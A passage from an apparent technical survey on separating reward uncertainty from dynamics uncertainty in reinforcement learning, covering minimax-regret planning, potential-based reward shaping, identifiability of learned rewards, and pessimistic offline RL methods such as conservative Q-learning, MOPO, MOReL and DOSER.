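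The standard deviations are 20.1 and 20, so a robot that looks only at the total spread can't tell the routes apart. Suppose it can also take a detour that returns 0 for certain. If the choice is between Route 1 and the detour, asking Alice about lava first is worth 4 points on average, because half the time the robot learns that Route 1 is worth 8. Checking the ground is worth nothing, since Route 1 has a negative average return whether the ground is dry or wet. If the choice is between Route 2 and the detour, checking the ground is worth 5 points and asking Alice is worth nothing.

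On Route 3, the two uncertainties interact because lava matters only if the ground is wet and Alice minds lava. If the beliefs about reward and dynamics are independent, we can calculate a dynamics part the same way as the reward part, but averaging over rewards first. Each part is 100, so the interaction accounts for the other 100 of the total variance of 300. Learning either the reward or the dynamics removes 100 of the variance on average, and learning the other then removes the remaining 200. Learning one is worth 5 points, and learning both is worth 7.5. If Alice says she doesn't mind lava, the robot doesn't need to check the ground.

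When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the three parts have simple formulas. Let w̄ and Σ_w be the mean and covariance of the weights, and Φ̄ and Σ_Φ the mean and covariance of the route's feature totals across possible dynamics. Then

Var(G) = Φ̄ᵀ Σ_w Φ̄ + w̄ᵀ Σ_Φ w̄ + tr(Σ_w Σ_Φ),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The terms are the reward part, the dynamics part and the interaction. On Route 3, the lava weight is 0 or −40, which has a variance of 400, and the number of lava steps is 0 or 1, which has a variance of 0.25. The terms are 0.5² × 400, 20² × 0.25 and 400 × 0.25, or 100 each.

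A large variance in a route's return doesn't always justify asking Alice a question. If the detour also returned 40 points less whenever Alice minded lava, Route 1 would keep its variance of 404, but her answer would no longer affect which route was better. The robot should therefore split the variance of the difference between two routes' returns. When beliefs about the reward and the dynamics are linked, as they are after Alice's detour around the mud, the law of total variance still holds, but the share it gives to each source depends on which one we fix first.

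### What common methods measure

A value function predicts the return from a state, a single number that depends on both the rewards and the dynamics. If an ensemble of value functions learns both from limited data and one member predicts 10 while another predicts −30, the disagreement could come from uncertainty about the rewards or about the dynamics.

A designed reward creates a worse problem because every ensemble member trains on the same formula, and their disagreement therefore reflects none of the uncertainty about the true reward. Suppose the formula gives lava a weight of 0, and the members differ only in whether they expect dry or wet ground. For Route 1, which crosses the lava, they predict 10 and 6, a variance of 4. For Route 2, they predict 10 and −30, a variance of 400. An agent that avoided disagreement would choose Route 1, and more driving data would make it more confident.

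To represent uncertainty about the reward, each ensemble member could train on a different reward drawn from the inverse reward design posterior. Disagreement between members would then reflect uncertainty about both the reward and the environment, but would not show how much came from each.

An ensemble of dynamics models, each trained to predict the next state, captures only uncertainty about the environment. If the models were trained on data from another robot that had often driven over lava, their predictions for lava would agree, and a penalty based on their disagreement would be small there, regardless of how Alice felt about driving over it.

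To separate uncertainty about the reward from uncertainty about the environment, a planner can evaluate each route under every pairing of a sampled reward with a sampled dynamics model, then use the resulting grid of returns to calculate how much uncertainty comes from each source. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the planner can reuse each model's simulations for every reward. With 10 dynamics models and 100 rewards, it simulates the route under each of the 10 models, records the feature totals, and calculates each of the 1,000 returns as a weighted sum of those totals.

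### Planning with known dynamics and an uncertain reward

A reward-uncertain Markov decision process isolates uncertainty about the reward. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) defines it as having known transition probabilities and a set R of feasible rewards in place of a single reward function. Linear constraints on the rewards, such as "a step on lava is worth between −50 and 0", define R.

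Regan and Boutilier choose a policy for such a problem by minimax regret, the rule that Zhang and colleagues' agent used to choose its questions. Write f for a policy's occupancy measure, so that its return under reward r is r·f. They solve

min over f of [max over r in R and g of (r·g − r·f)],

where g ranges over all the policies the agent could have followed instead. For each policy, this finds the reward under which it falls furthest short of the best alternative, and then picks the policy with the smallest shortfall. If that shortfall is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever feasible reward is the true one.

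Suppose crossing a patch of unfamiliar ground returns 10 if Alice doesn't mind and −1 if she does, while the detour still returns 0. A planner that maximizes the worst return takes the detour, because crossing could return −1. A planner that uses minimax regret crosses, because the worst regret is 1 for crossing and 10 for the detour. If crossing returned −30 when Alice minded, its worst regret would be 30, and both planners would take the detour.

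Regret also avoids the problem with constants that made Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at cautious planning fail, because a constant added to every route's return raises r·g and r·f equally. However, planning with regret takes more computation. A planner can find the best worst-case return one step at a time, but the same method would overstate regret, because it would let the imagined adversary choose a different reward at each step. Regan and Boutilier instead alternate between two problems. One finds the best policy against a short list of rewards, and the other searches for a feasible reward that gives this policy higher regret and adds it to the list. The exact search was practical only for small problems, but an approximate version was much faster, with an average error well under 10%.

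The policy also helps decide what to ask. Each question has the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is halfway between the current bounds on that reward. One strategy asks about the reward with the widest bounds. The other multiplies the width of the bounds by how often the current policy, or the rival policy that gives it the most regret, would visit that state and take that action.

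The researchers tested both strategies on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, and simulated the user's answers. The strategy that took visits into account found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By the end, the total width of the bounds was still 67.8% of its original value. The strategy that always asked about the widest bounds cut the total to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions that covered only 12% of the 900 rewards.

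Most of the uncertainty about the reward therefore did not affect which actions were best, at least in these problems. But this depends on the dynamics, which the method takes as given. The method skips questions about states that a good policy would rarely visit. If rain later makes the robot slide into those states, their rewards will matter, and the guarantee on regret will no longer apply.

### Bonuses that depend on the design dynamics

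So far, the reward and the dynamics have been separate, and the agent could be uncertain about one and sure of the other. In practice, a designed reward often contains assumptions about the dynamics. In reward shaping, for example, designers give points for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster. These points make sense because the steps usually lead to something the designer wants.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal on the right. If the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right, a step right scores 2 and a step left scores −1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes right and comes back. Without discounting, it can earn more than 100 by repeating this enough times. The same thing happened in a more complicated bicycle simulation in 1998,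 where the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point because the reward did not penalise riding away from the goal.

The slides present a remedy that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus for moving from s to s′ of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any route, once discounting is applied, the γΦ(s₁) gained on entering state s₁ cancels the Φ(s₁) lost on leaving it. Only the starting state's potential remains, so every route from a given start earns the same total bonus, and the best policy does not change. For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each position to the right gives +3 for a step right and −3 for a step left, so going back and forth gains nothing.

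A shaping bonus derived from a potential function over states leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the dynamics are. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other shaping bonus changes the best policy for some combination of dynamics and reward.

The guarantee requires the bonus to depend on the state the agent actually reaches. Suppose that on Alice's maps, a robot can drive north to a gate or east to a ditch. It then earns 3 points from the gate or 1 from the ditch. Alice gives the gate a potential of 5 and every other state 0, with no discounting. Because north always leads to the gate on her maps, she writes the bonus as +5 for driving north and −5 for leaving the gate. In deployment, someone has rebuilt the paths, so north leads to the ditch and east to the gate.

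| | North, design map | East, design map | North, rebuilt paths | East, rebuilt paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bonus for driving north | 3 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Bonus for reaching the gate | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both versions agree with the true return on the design map, but on the rebuilt paths the bonus for driving north sends the robot into the ditch. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) describes the same problem in rewards learned from an expert's behaviour. A reward for a state and action can contain a potential evaluated at the next state under the original dynamics. When the dynamics change, that potential no longer matches the state the action actually leads to.

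A change in the discount factor can cause a similar error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, if potential shaping doesn't alter the behaviour a learner observes, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to give the right policy under a different discount factor. Suppose a designer sets each state's potential to minus its distance from the goal and writes the shaping bonus F with γ = 0.9. A robot that stands still ten steps away earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds up to 10 points, the same as the total bonus for going to the goal. If someone retrains the robot with a discount factor of 0.99 but leaves 0.9 in F, standing still earns 100 points, while going to the goal earns about 14 in bonuses. The robot then stays put unless the goal gives it more than about 94 points on arrival.

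### Testing under different dynamics

Potentials don't change behaviour, so watching behaviour can't reveal them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed distribution of starting states, an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on parts of the problem the expert never reaches. Alice's lava weight falls in the unreached part. Her +5 for driving north is potential shaping, so behaviour doesn't reveal it even though the robot visits every state involved.

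The ambiguity can be larger if the reward depends on where each step ends up. Suppose the command to drive north succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise puts the robot in a ditch. A reward of 10 for success and −10 for the ditch averages 8 per attempt, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 80 for the ditch, so both give the same behaviour. If rain raises the chance of ending up in the ditch to 50%, the averages become 0 and 40. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever the dynamics have changed, you can pick any average under the new dynamics and find a reward that gives it but looks the same as the true reward under the old dynamics.

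This theorem does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and action, because then points can't be shifted between outcomes. Skalse and colleagues' results describe what infinite data can rule out, not how often a learner picks a bad candidate. A designer who writes −10 for the ditch on purpose is unlikely to have meant 80. But if Alice did write 80, her tests can't catch the mistake, since the robot behaves the same way with either value.

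Observing behaviour under different dynamics narrows the set of rewards that could explain it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which the behaviour of several experts with the same reward but different dynamics determines that reward up to an added constant. In the gate example, a single test on the rebuilt paths would have exposed the bonus for driving north.

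The dynamics have to differ enough, however. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, in which the expert wants to be in state 1. Under one set of dynamics, the expert's actions have no effect on where it goes, and under the other, one action slightly changes the odds of reaching each state. Together, these dynamics meet the usual mathematical condition for identifying the reward. Yet a reward that prefers state 0 explains the expert's behaviour under both almost perfectly, because the expert could do little to reach state 1 in either case. An agent that optimizes this reward performs badly under a third set of dynamics, where its actions matter more.

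They replace the usual yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the dynamics are. If experts are observed under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, a reward that nearly explains their behaviour transfers to any other dynamics with limited loss. A single expert is enough if the new dynamics are close to the old ones. Alice may therefore learn less from ten test maps on which the robot can barely steer than from one on which it can.

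### Rewarding a state for where it leads

A designer can also make the mistake of giving points for being in a useful state, without taking them away when the agent leaves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how little of this it takes to cause serious harm. They call it conflating reward with value. The reward is what a state is worth in itself, and the value V* also counts what the best policy can expect to earn afterwards. A designed reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

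r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*.

Their example has three states, which we can picture as a delivery robot's work. The robot waits for an order at 0 points per step, and an order arrives with probability ε. It then goes to a loading dock, losing 1 point, and delivers the parcel for M points before returning to wait. It can also stay at the dock, losing another point each step. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

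With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the best policy earns about 0.97 points per step, mostly from deliveries. Because orders are rare, the value of being at the dock with a parcel is about 97 points higher than that of waiting. The value of the delivery state is only about 2 points higher than that of the dock state.

Suppose the designer gives 5 points per step at the dock instead of −1. Making deliveries now earns about 1.03 points per step on average and staying at the dock earns 5, so the robot never delivers the parcel. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any designed reward above 0.99 at the dock has this effect, even though a delivery is worth 100. In the formula, β only has to exceed about 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the robot ends up with a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough.

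The same belief about the dock would do no harm as a potential. If the dock had a potential of 5, the robot would gain 5 points on arriving, lose 5 on leaving and gain nothing for staying. The designer could also leave the reward alone and put the belief into the robot's initial value estimates. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping bonuses. If the road from the dock closed, a bonus for being at the dock would stay at 5, but the value estimates change as the robot learns, so it could discover that the dock is no longer useful.

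Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where the agent can't often reach high-reward states but can often visit states with high value and low reward. They point to the racing boat that circled for targets, and to an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward fitted to human feedback. Players have to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly.

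Asking people instead of writing the reward by hand doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Regan and Boutilier noted that rewards are hard to specify partly because people may call a state good when it makes other good states reachable. Their own questions do not address this. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same state and take the future into account, a standard learning method that ignores this recovers the value function instead of the reward. In the delivery example with ε = 0.01, the robot then stays at the dock whenever a delivery is worth more than about 1.01 points.

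Fixing this requires a better model of how people choose. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe a model that scores a short clip of behaviour by the rewards along it plus the value of the state where it ends, and learns both rewards and values from people's choices. If Alice prefers a clip that ends at the dock, the model can explain her choice by giving the dock a high value without giving it a high reward.

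### Evidence that separation changes decisions

There is little direct evidence on whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps an agent. Regan and Boutilier's experiments assume that the dynamics are known, while Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the reward is known and prove results about planning without running experiments. Neither study tests whether an agent uncertain about both does better with separate estimates than with a single combined one.

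The rankings of algorithms shifted in the grid tests by Wibowo and colleagues, which suggests that the source of a problem can affect which method handles it best. This indirectly supports separating the two kinds of uncertainty. But a deployed agent would have to diagnose the source itself, and a wrong diagnosis could be worse than none. For example, the agent might keep collecting driving data to settle a question that only Alice could answer.

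The three routes suggest that separation helps most when information is hard to get and the agent can gather only one kind. It matters less if the agent takes the detour whenever the total spread is large, since it then treats Routes 1 and 2 the same way. One could test this in Lavaland by adding patches of mud with unknown grip and letting the robot either ask one question or make one test drive on each map. The test would compare a robot that chooses using the separate parts with one that is given only the total.

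## How pessimism works in offline reinforcement learning

A robot that can't ask Alice questions or make a test drive has to decide using the data it already has. In offline reinforcement learning, that data is a fixed log of steps, each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. This approach suits hospital records, because a program shouldn't experiment on patients. The log rarely covers everything a policy could do, so most methods use some form of pessimism. They score each choice by a low estimate of its value, deducting more where there is less data.

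### Values that are too high

Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Q-learning does this by repeatedly moving Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The maximum runs over every action available there, including those missing from the log.

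Suppose a vehicle in the log always turns left at a certain junction, and turning left is worth 5. A neural network also estimates a value for turning right, and with no data to correct it, that estimate could be anything. If it is 8, the learner takes the maximum, 8, as the value of the junction, raises its estimates for the roads leading there, and ends up with a policy that turns right. An online learner would then try the right turn, find that it was worth 2, and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it. If the network had returned 1, the maximum would have stayed at 5. The errors that spread are therefore overestimates, for the same reason that an optimizer tends to find the states where a designed reward is too high.

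The resulting estimates can be far too high. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou et al., 2020) compared the values that several methods predicted for their own policies with what the policies actually earned. On one log from a simulated one-legged hopping robot, taking the lower of two networks' predictions, a common precaution, overestimated the value by about 26 trillion. Taking the lowest of twenty still overestimated it by 885,000.

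### Deducting for uncertainty

Suppose a learner must choose between two slot machines, or "arms", using a log of 100 pulls of arm A, with an average reward of 0.6, and one pull of arm B, with a reward of 0.9. A learner that compares averages picks B. A pessimistic learner first subtracts 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of pulls of that arm. This leaves A with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and B with 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the learner picks A.

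The percentages here assume that individual rewards vary around each arm's true value with a standard deviation of 1. When A is truly worth 0.6 and B only 0.3, comparing averages wrongly picks B in 38% of logs like this one, and the deduction cuts that to 12%. But the deduction also makes the learner miss B more often when B is better. When B is truly worth 0.9, comparing averages picks it 62% of the time and the pessimistic learner only 28%.

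The deduction has to be larger when there are more arms. With twenty arms like B, each worth 0.3 and pulled once, the highest of the twenty rewards averages about 2.2. Subtracting 1 leaves about 1.2, which still beats A. A deduction of 3/√n covers the errors of all 21 arms at once in about 95% of logs. It leaves A with 0.3 and the best of the others with about −0.8.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this to decisions with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h, it uses the log to estimate the reward and the value of the next state, then computes

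Q̂(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated next value − Γ(s, a).

The algorithm raises any negative result to 0, caps results at the maximum reward the remaining steps could earn, and chooses the action with the highest Q̂. Γ must be an uncertainty quantifier, which means that with high probability every estimate is within Γ of the true value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this pessimism as the reverse of the usual practice in online learning, where the algorithm adds a bonus to encourage the agent to visit uncertain places.

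If Γ is valid, the policy's shortfall compared with the best policy π* is at most

2 × Σ E[Γ(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps and the expectation over the states and actions that π* itself would visit. The proof is short in the case of the slot machines. The best arm's true value is at most its reduced score plus 2Γ. The chosen arm's true value is at least its own reduced score, which is at least as high as the best arm's. The shortfall is therefore at most 2Γ for the best arm, and the other arms don't come into it.

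For example, suppose the best route has five steps, each recorded 100 times, and Γ = 3/√n. The limit on the shortfall is 2 × 5 × 0.3 = 3, even if the log contains thousands of other actions tried only once. If one of the five steps appears only once in the log, the limit rises to 8.4, which guarantees nothing if a route can earn at most 5.

The theorem assumes that the log comes from the environment in which the policy will act, but it assumes nothing about how much of that environment the log covers or how the actions were chosen. If someone rebuilds the paths after the robot records the log, a step with a thousand records and a small Γ can still lead somewhere other than its recorded destination.

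The hard part in practice is finding Γ. Jin and colleagues give a formula for problems in which the rewards and dynamics are linear in a known list of features φ:

Γ = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where Λ adds up φφᵀ over the log, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Like the Mahalanobis distance used to detect novelty, it is small in directions where the log has plenty of data. They also prove that no method could do much better in the worst case for these problems, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

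In problems with few enough states to count visits, a simple choice for the deduction Γ is proportional to H/√n, where H is the number of steps in an episode and n is the number of records of the action in that state. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes this as overly pessimistic and favours replacing H with the standard deviation of the return from that point. If an episode has 100 steps but the return after an action has a standard deviation of about 2, then with 100 records the simple deduction is 10 and the variance-based one is 0.2, ignoring constants.

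### Penalties inside a learned model

Other methods train a model of the dynamics on the log, then run an ordinary learning algorithm inside that model. The algorithm will exploit any place where the model wrongly predicts a good outcome, so these methods have to discourage it from visiting such places.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward during practice with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

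where u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error for that step. Their theory also sets λ. If the model predicts the wrong next state, the mistake can cost no more than the largest possible future return, so λ can be γ × r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, and a model error of 0.01 cancels nearly a whole step's reward. With a valid u, the policy's return in the penalized model is a lower limit on its true return, and the shortfall again depends on the uncertainty along the path of whichever policy it is compared with.

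However, the true error of a neural network is unknown, so the practical version of MOPO departs from the theory. Several networks each predict the next state and a standard deviation, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. Yu and colleagues state that this estimate has no guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty in MOPO-style methods typically measures how much the models disagree, and therefore the uncertainty that more data would reduce. MOPO's original formula also includes randomness in the environment, so the penalty stays large on a slippery patch even after a robot has crossed it thousands of times.

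The penalty still lets a policy depart from the logged behavior when the gain is large enough. In one test, the log came from a simulated two-legged runner that had learned to run, and the researchers replaced the recorded rewards with rewards for running and jumping. Under the new reward, the best recorded episode scored 1,809 and MOPO's policy scored 4,017. None of the methods without a dynamics model scored above 1,070.

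*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead draws a hard boundary between known and unknown state-action pairs. A detector labels a pair known if it can guarantee that the model's error there is below a set limit, and unknown otherwise. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it loses κ points per step.

Suppose a familiar route earns 4 and a shortcut earns 9 if the model is right, but the shortcut crosses two cells where u is 0.5 each. MOPO's total penalty for the shortcut is then λ, so its agent takes the shortcut if λ is below 5 and the familiar route if λ is above 5. MOReL's agent takes the familiar route if the detector flags either cell, because its simulated trip ends there. Yu and colleagues consider MOPO's softer penalty an advantage because a policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

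MOReL's guarantee depends on how soon the best policy would first do something unknown. Apart from errors that shrink with more data and computation, the shortfall is at most

(2 r_max/(1 − γ)) × E[γᵀ],

where T is the step at which this happens. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is about 73 points if T is 100 and about 1.3 if T is 500. For comparison, the best possible return is 100.

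More recent work keeps both designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to each imagined step and uses the algorithm PPO to train policies for physical robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts an imagined trip short when it reaches an unfamiliar action, and proves that this is equivalent to planning with a MOReL-style final state. This final state gives a reward of 0 instead of a large negative reward, so it deters the agent only if continuing would have brought more reward. The same is true of the zero that Yang and colleagues give to unfamiliar images.

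### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, needs neither a dynamics model nor an estimate of uncertainty. It trains Q to fit the log as usual, but adds a second term to the quantity it minimizes:

α × (log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the logged actions in s),

where the sum runs over all actions. The first part is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so minimizing it pushes down whichever actions currently look best. The second part pushes up the actions in the log. An action that looks good and appears often gets pushed both ways and barely moves. An action that looks good and rarely appears is pushed down, with little data to hold it up.

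For the two slot machines, we can solve for the values that minimize the whole expression.

| α | Value of A (100 pulls, average 0.6) | Value of B (one pull, 0.9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.84 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.45 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | −0.87 | A |

The value of A ends up slightly above its average in the last row. The method guarantees only that a policy's average value across its actions is underestimated, provided α is large enough, so individual estimates can still be too high. This makes it less pessimistic than a method that lowers every value. Kumar and colleagues prove the guarantee for tables of values, linear models and some neural networks, but leave deep networks in general as an open question. On the hopping robot's log, where the other estimates were off by thousands or trillions, conservative Q-learning underestimated its policy's value by about 7.

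| Method | What it needs besides the log | Where the caution enters |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value iteration | A valid limit on the error of every value estimate | Subtracts the limit from each value |
| MOPO | A dynamics model, an estimate of its error, and λ | Lowers the reward for uncertain steps |
| MOReL | A dynamics model, a test of where it is accurate, and κ | Ends the episode at the first unknown step |
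| Conservative Q-learning | α | Lowers the values of actions that look good but are rare in the log |

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also affect what an agent does when the reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard logs with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents using five offline algorithms on 15 logs of simulated robots that hop, walk or run, and on 15 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects.

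In the hopping task, the robot has to move forward as fast as it can without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did significantly better than the policies that produced the log, and better than a program that copied the log. In a few cases they also beat policies trained on the true reward. They kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards gave any incentive to do so.

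A sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were maximizing the given reward under the constraint that it stay within the states and actions in the log. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. The log is also biased. The simulator stops recording when the robot falls, so a long recording is one in which the robot stayed up, and these recordings usually have higher true returns. An action that causes a fall takes the learner to the edge of the data, and the learner gives whatever lies beyond that edge a very low value, so it avoids falling.

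One example is a grid with a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. Recordings that touched the lava ended early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration learned to reach the key with all three wrong rewards. The program that copied the log failed because it copied each recorded action regardless of where the recording was heading.

The effect has limits that fit this explanation. All the logs of the two-legged runner are 1,000 steps long, so length doesn't indicate quality, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the logged behaviour. Logs that mixed many policies offered many ways to stay within the data, some good and some bad, and policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true one. The algorithm also mattered. ATAC and PSPI, two methods proven to be pessimistic, were the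 most robust to wrong rewards among methods that maximize a return, while conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walking robot.

The design probably helped, because the researchers removed the final step of each fall from the log when they trained the hopping and walking robots on wrong rewards. If they had left it in, a fall would have been a familiar event with a known value of 0 afterwards. A learner with reversed rewards loses points for every step of good running, so falling would have looked like a way to stop the losses.

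Li and colleagues prove that an offline learner can do well if either the reward is right or the log is biased in a helpful direction. To test whether deleting data could make an agent safe, they took a benchmark of tasks with safety costs, removed every step that incurred a cost, and ran ATAC and PSPI without any safety constraint. The results were comparable to the best specialised method for each task, and costs were generally low except in tasks that involved circling. They describe the results as preliminary.

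People still provide the guidance here by deciding what to record and when to stop. If a supervisor ended every recording when the robot came near lava, the log would reflect her judgment that the robot should avoid lava, even if the reward did not. But the bias in the data can also conflict with what the user wants, and Li and colleagues warn that the right reward would not then produce the right behaviour.

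The finding also makes the results of other studies harder to interpret, because the reward may contribute little to a high score on these logs. Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a control. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst result from the three wrong rewards is 80, at most 20 points of an algorithm's score depend on its use of the reward.

### Penalizing only harmful departures

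Pessimistic methods usually penalize unfamiliar actions regardless of whether they might be good. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents DOSER, a method that tries to distinguish good unfamiliar actions from bad ones. It uses two diffusion models, networks trained to remove artificial noise from data. One is trained on the logged actions and the other on the logged states. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it, uses the action model to remove the noise, and takes the reconstruction error as a novelty score.

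A dynamics model then predicts the next state that the unfamiliar action leads to. DOSER counts the action as harmful if that state is also unfamiliar, or if it has a lower value than the state the best familiar action would reach. It pushes the Q-values of harmful actions towards the lowest possible return. For the remaining unfamiliar actions, it sets a target based on the value of the best familiar action plus a bonus for the better next state. An unusual steering movement that brings a car back to the middle of its lane could therefore receive a bonus, while one that takes it off the road would not.

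DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine logs from the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-learning averaged 77.6, and the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 93.0. A version of DOSER that penalized all unfamiliar actions equally averaged 91.6, so distinguishing harmful actions from useful ones added about 1.6 points. The largest gain, from 58.8 to 63.0, was on a log of mixed quality. Most of DOSER's advantage over conservative Q-learning therefore came from other parts of its design, such as the detector. Each setting was run only four times.

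DOSER uses a learned dynamics model to predict where an action leads, and Wang and colleagues list the model's accuracy as a limitation. DOSER also uses learned values to decide which actions are useful, so its bonus is only as reliable as the reward those values were learned from.

### What the caution costs

A pessimistic learner can miss good behaviour in its own log. In Yu and colleagues' tests, one log of the hopping robot combined a million steps from an expert with a million from a weaker policy. Copying the log scored 111.9, while MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert level from logs that contain expert data, although in theory a well-calibrated penalty of the right size should lead only to safe improvements.

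*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert recordings with random behaviour and found that conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random behaviour grew. The method keeps a policy close to the log as a whole, so a log full of random actions pulls the policy towards them. More varied data raises the best return a learner could reach with the right reward, but Li and colleagues found that it can also make the learner more sensitive to errors in the reward.

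The size of the penalty is the hardest setting to choose. Wang and colleagues varied DOSER's penalty between 0.00001 and 1 and found that narrow logs needed a larger value to prevent overestimation, while varied logs needed a smaller one to avoid ruling out useful actions. The threshold for calling an action unfamiliar also had to change with the log, and too large a bonus for useful actions brought the overestimation back. An online learner could try several settings, but testing them offline would require the interaction that offline learning is meant to avoid, so someone has to choose the penalty before seeing how the policy behaves.

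## Applying pessimism to a designed reward

Pessimistic offline methods lower a choice's estimated value more when the logged data contains less evidence about it. A designer could treat a hand-written reward the same way, relying on it where someone has checked the behaviour it produces and deducting from it elsewhere.

| Offline reinforcement learning | Designed reward |
|---|---|
| A log of recorded steps | Design trajectories that a person watched and accepted |
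| The policy that produced the log | A trusted policy, whose behaviour people accept |
| Estimation error, from too few records | Reward uncertainty, from too few reviewed cases |
| States and actions missing from the log | States and actions missing from the reviewed trajectories |
| A deduction that grows where records are few | A deduction that grows as the agent leaves reviewed behaviour |

Suppose Alice has watched her robot take 100 steps on dirt, nine on grass and none on lava. She subtracts 3/√n points from the score for each step, where n is the number of steps she has watched on that terrain. A dirt step loses 0.3 points and a grass step loses 1. The deduction for lava is infinite, so the robot stays off it.

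### Where the analogy fails

The rewards in an offline log are usually correct. If a hospital records how each patient fared after a treatment, the average over many patients approaches the treatment's true value, so a pessimism deduction that shrinks with the number of records makes sense. A designed reward can be wrong about events that happen often. In the earlier driving example, the designed reward subtracted 0.5 points for a lane change when it should have subtracted 2. After 10,000 recorded lane changes, the pessimism deduction would be 0.03 points, but the error would still be 1.5.

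More driving doesn't teach the robot Alice's opinion of lava either, yet after 10,000 unwatched steps on it, a deduction based on visits would fall to 0.03. The count therefore has to include only steps that someone reviewed. Even that overstates the evidence, because the 1/√n rule suits independent noisy measurements. Alice's opinion of dirt is the same each time she sees it, so her hundredth approval of the same path adds almost nothing to her first.

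A log can also contain behaviour nobody approved, such as a lava crossing that a supervisor interrupted, and counting visits would then make lava look familiar. Someone has to recognise such steps to delete them, and a person who accepts a whole trip may have missed a bad step in it.

The designer's problem is easier than the offline learner's in one way, because a designer with a simulator can run both the new policy and the trusted policy and compare how much time each spends in different states.

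### A bound from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues use this comparison to limit how much harm a designed reward can do. They define a proxy reward as one that has a positive correlation, here called ρ, with the true reward under the trusted policy. A designed reward can meet this definition and still contain errors, even in familiar places.

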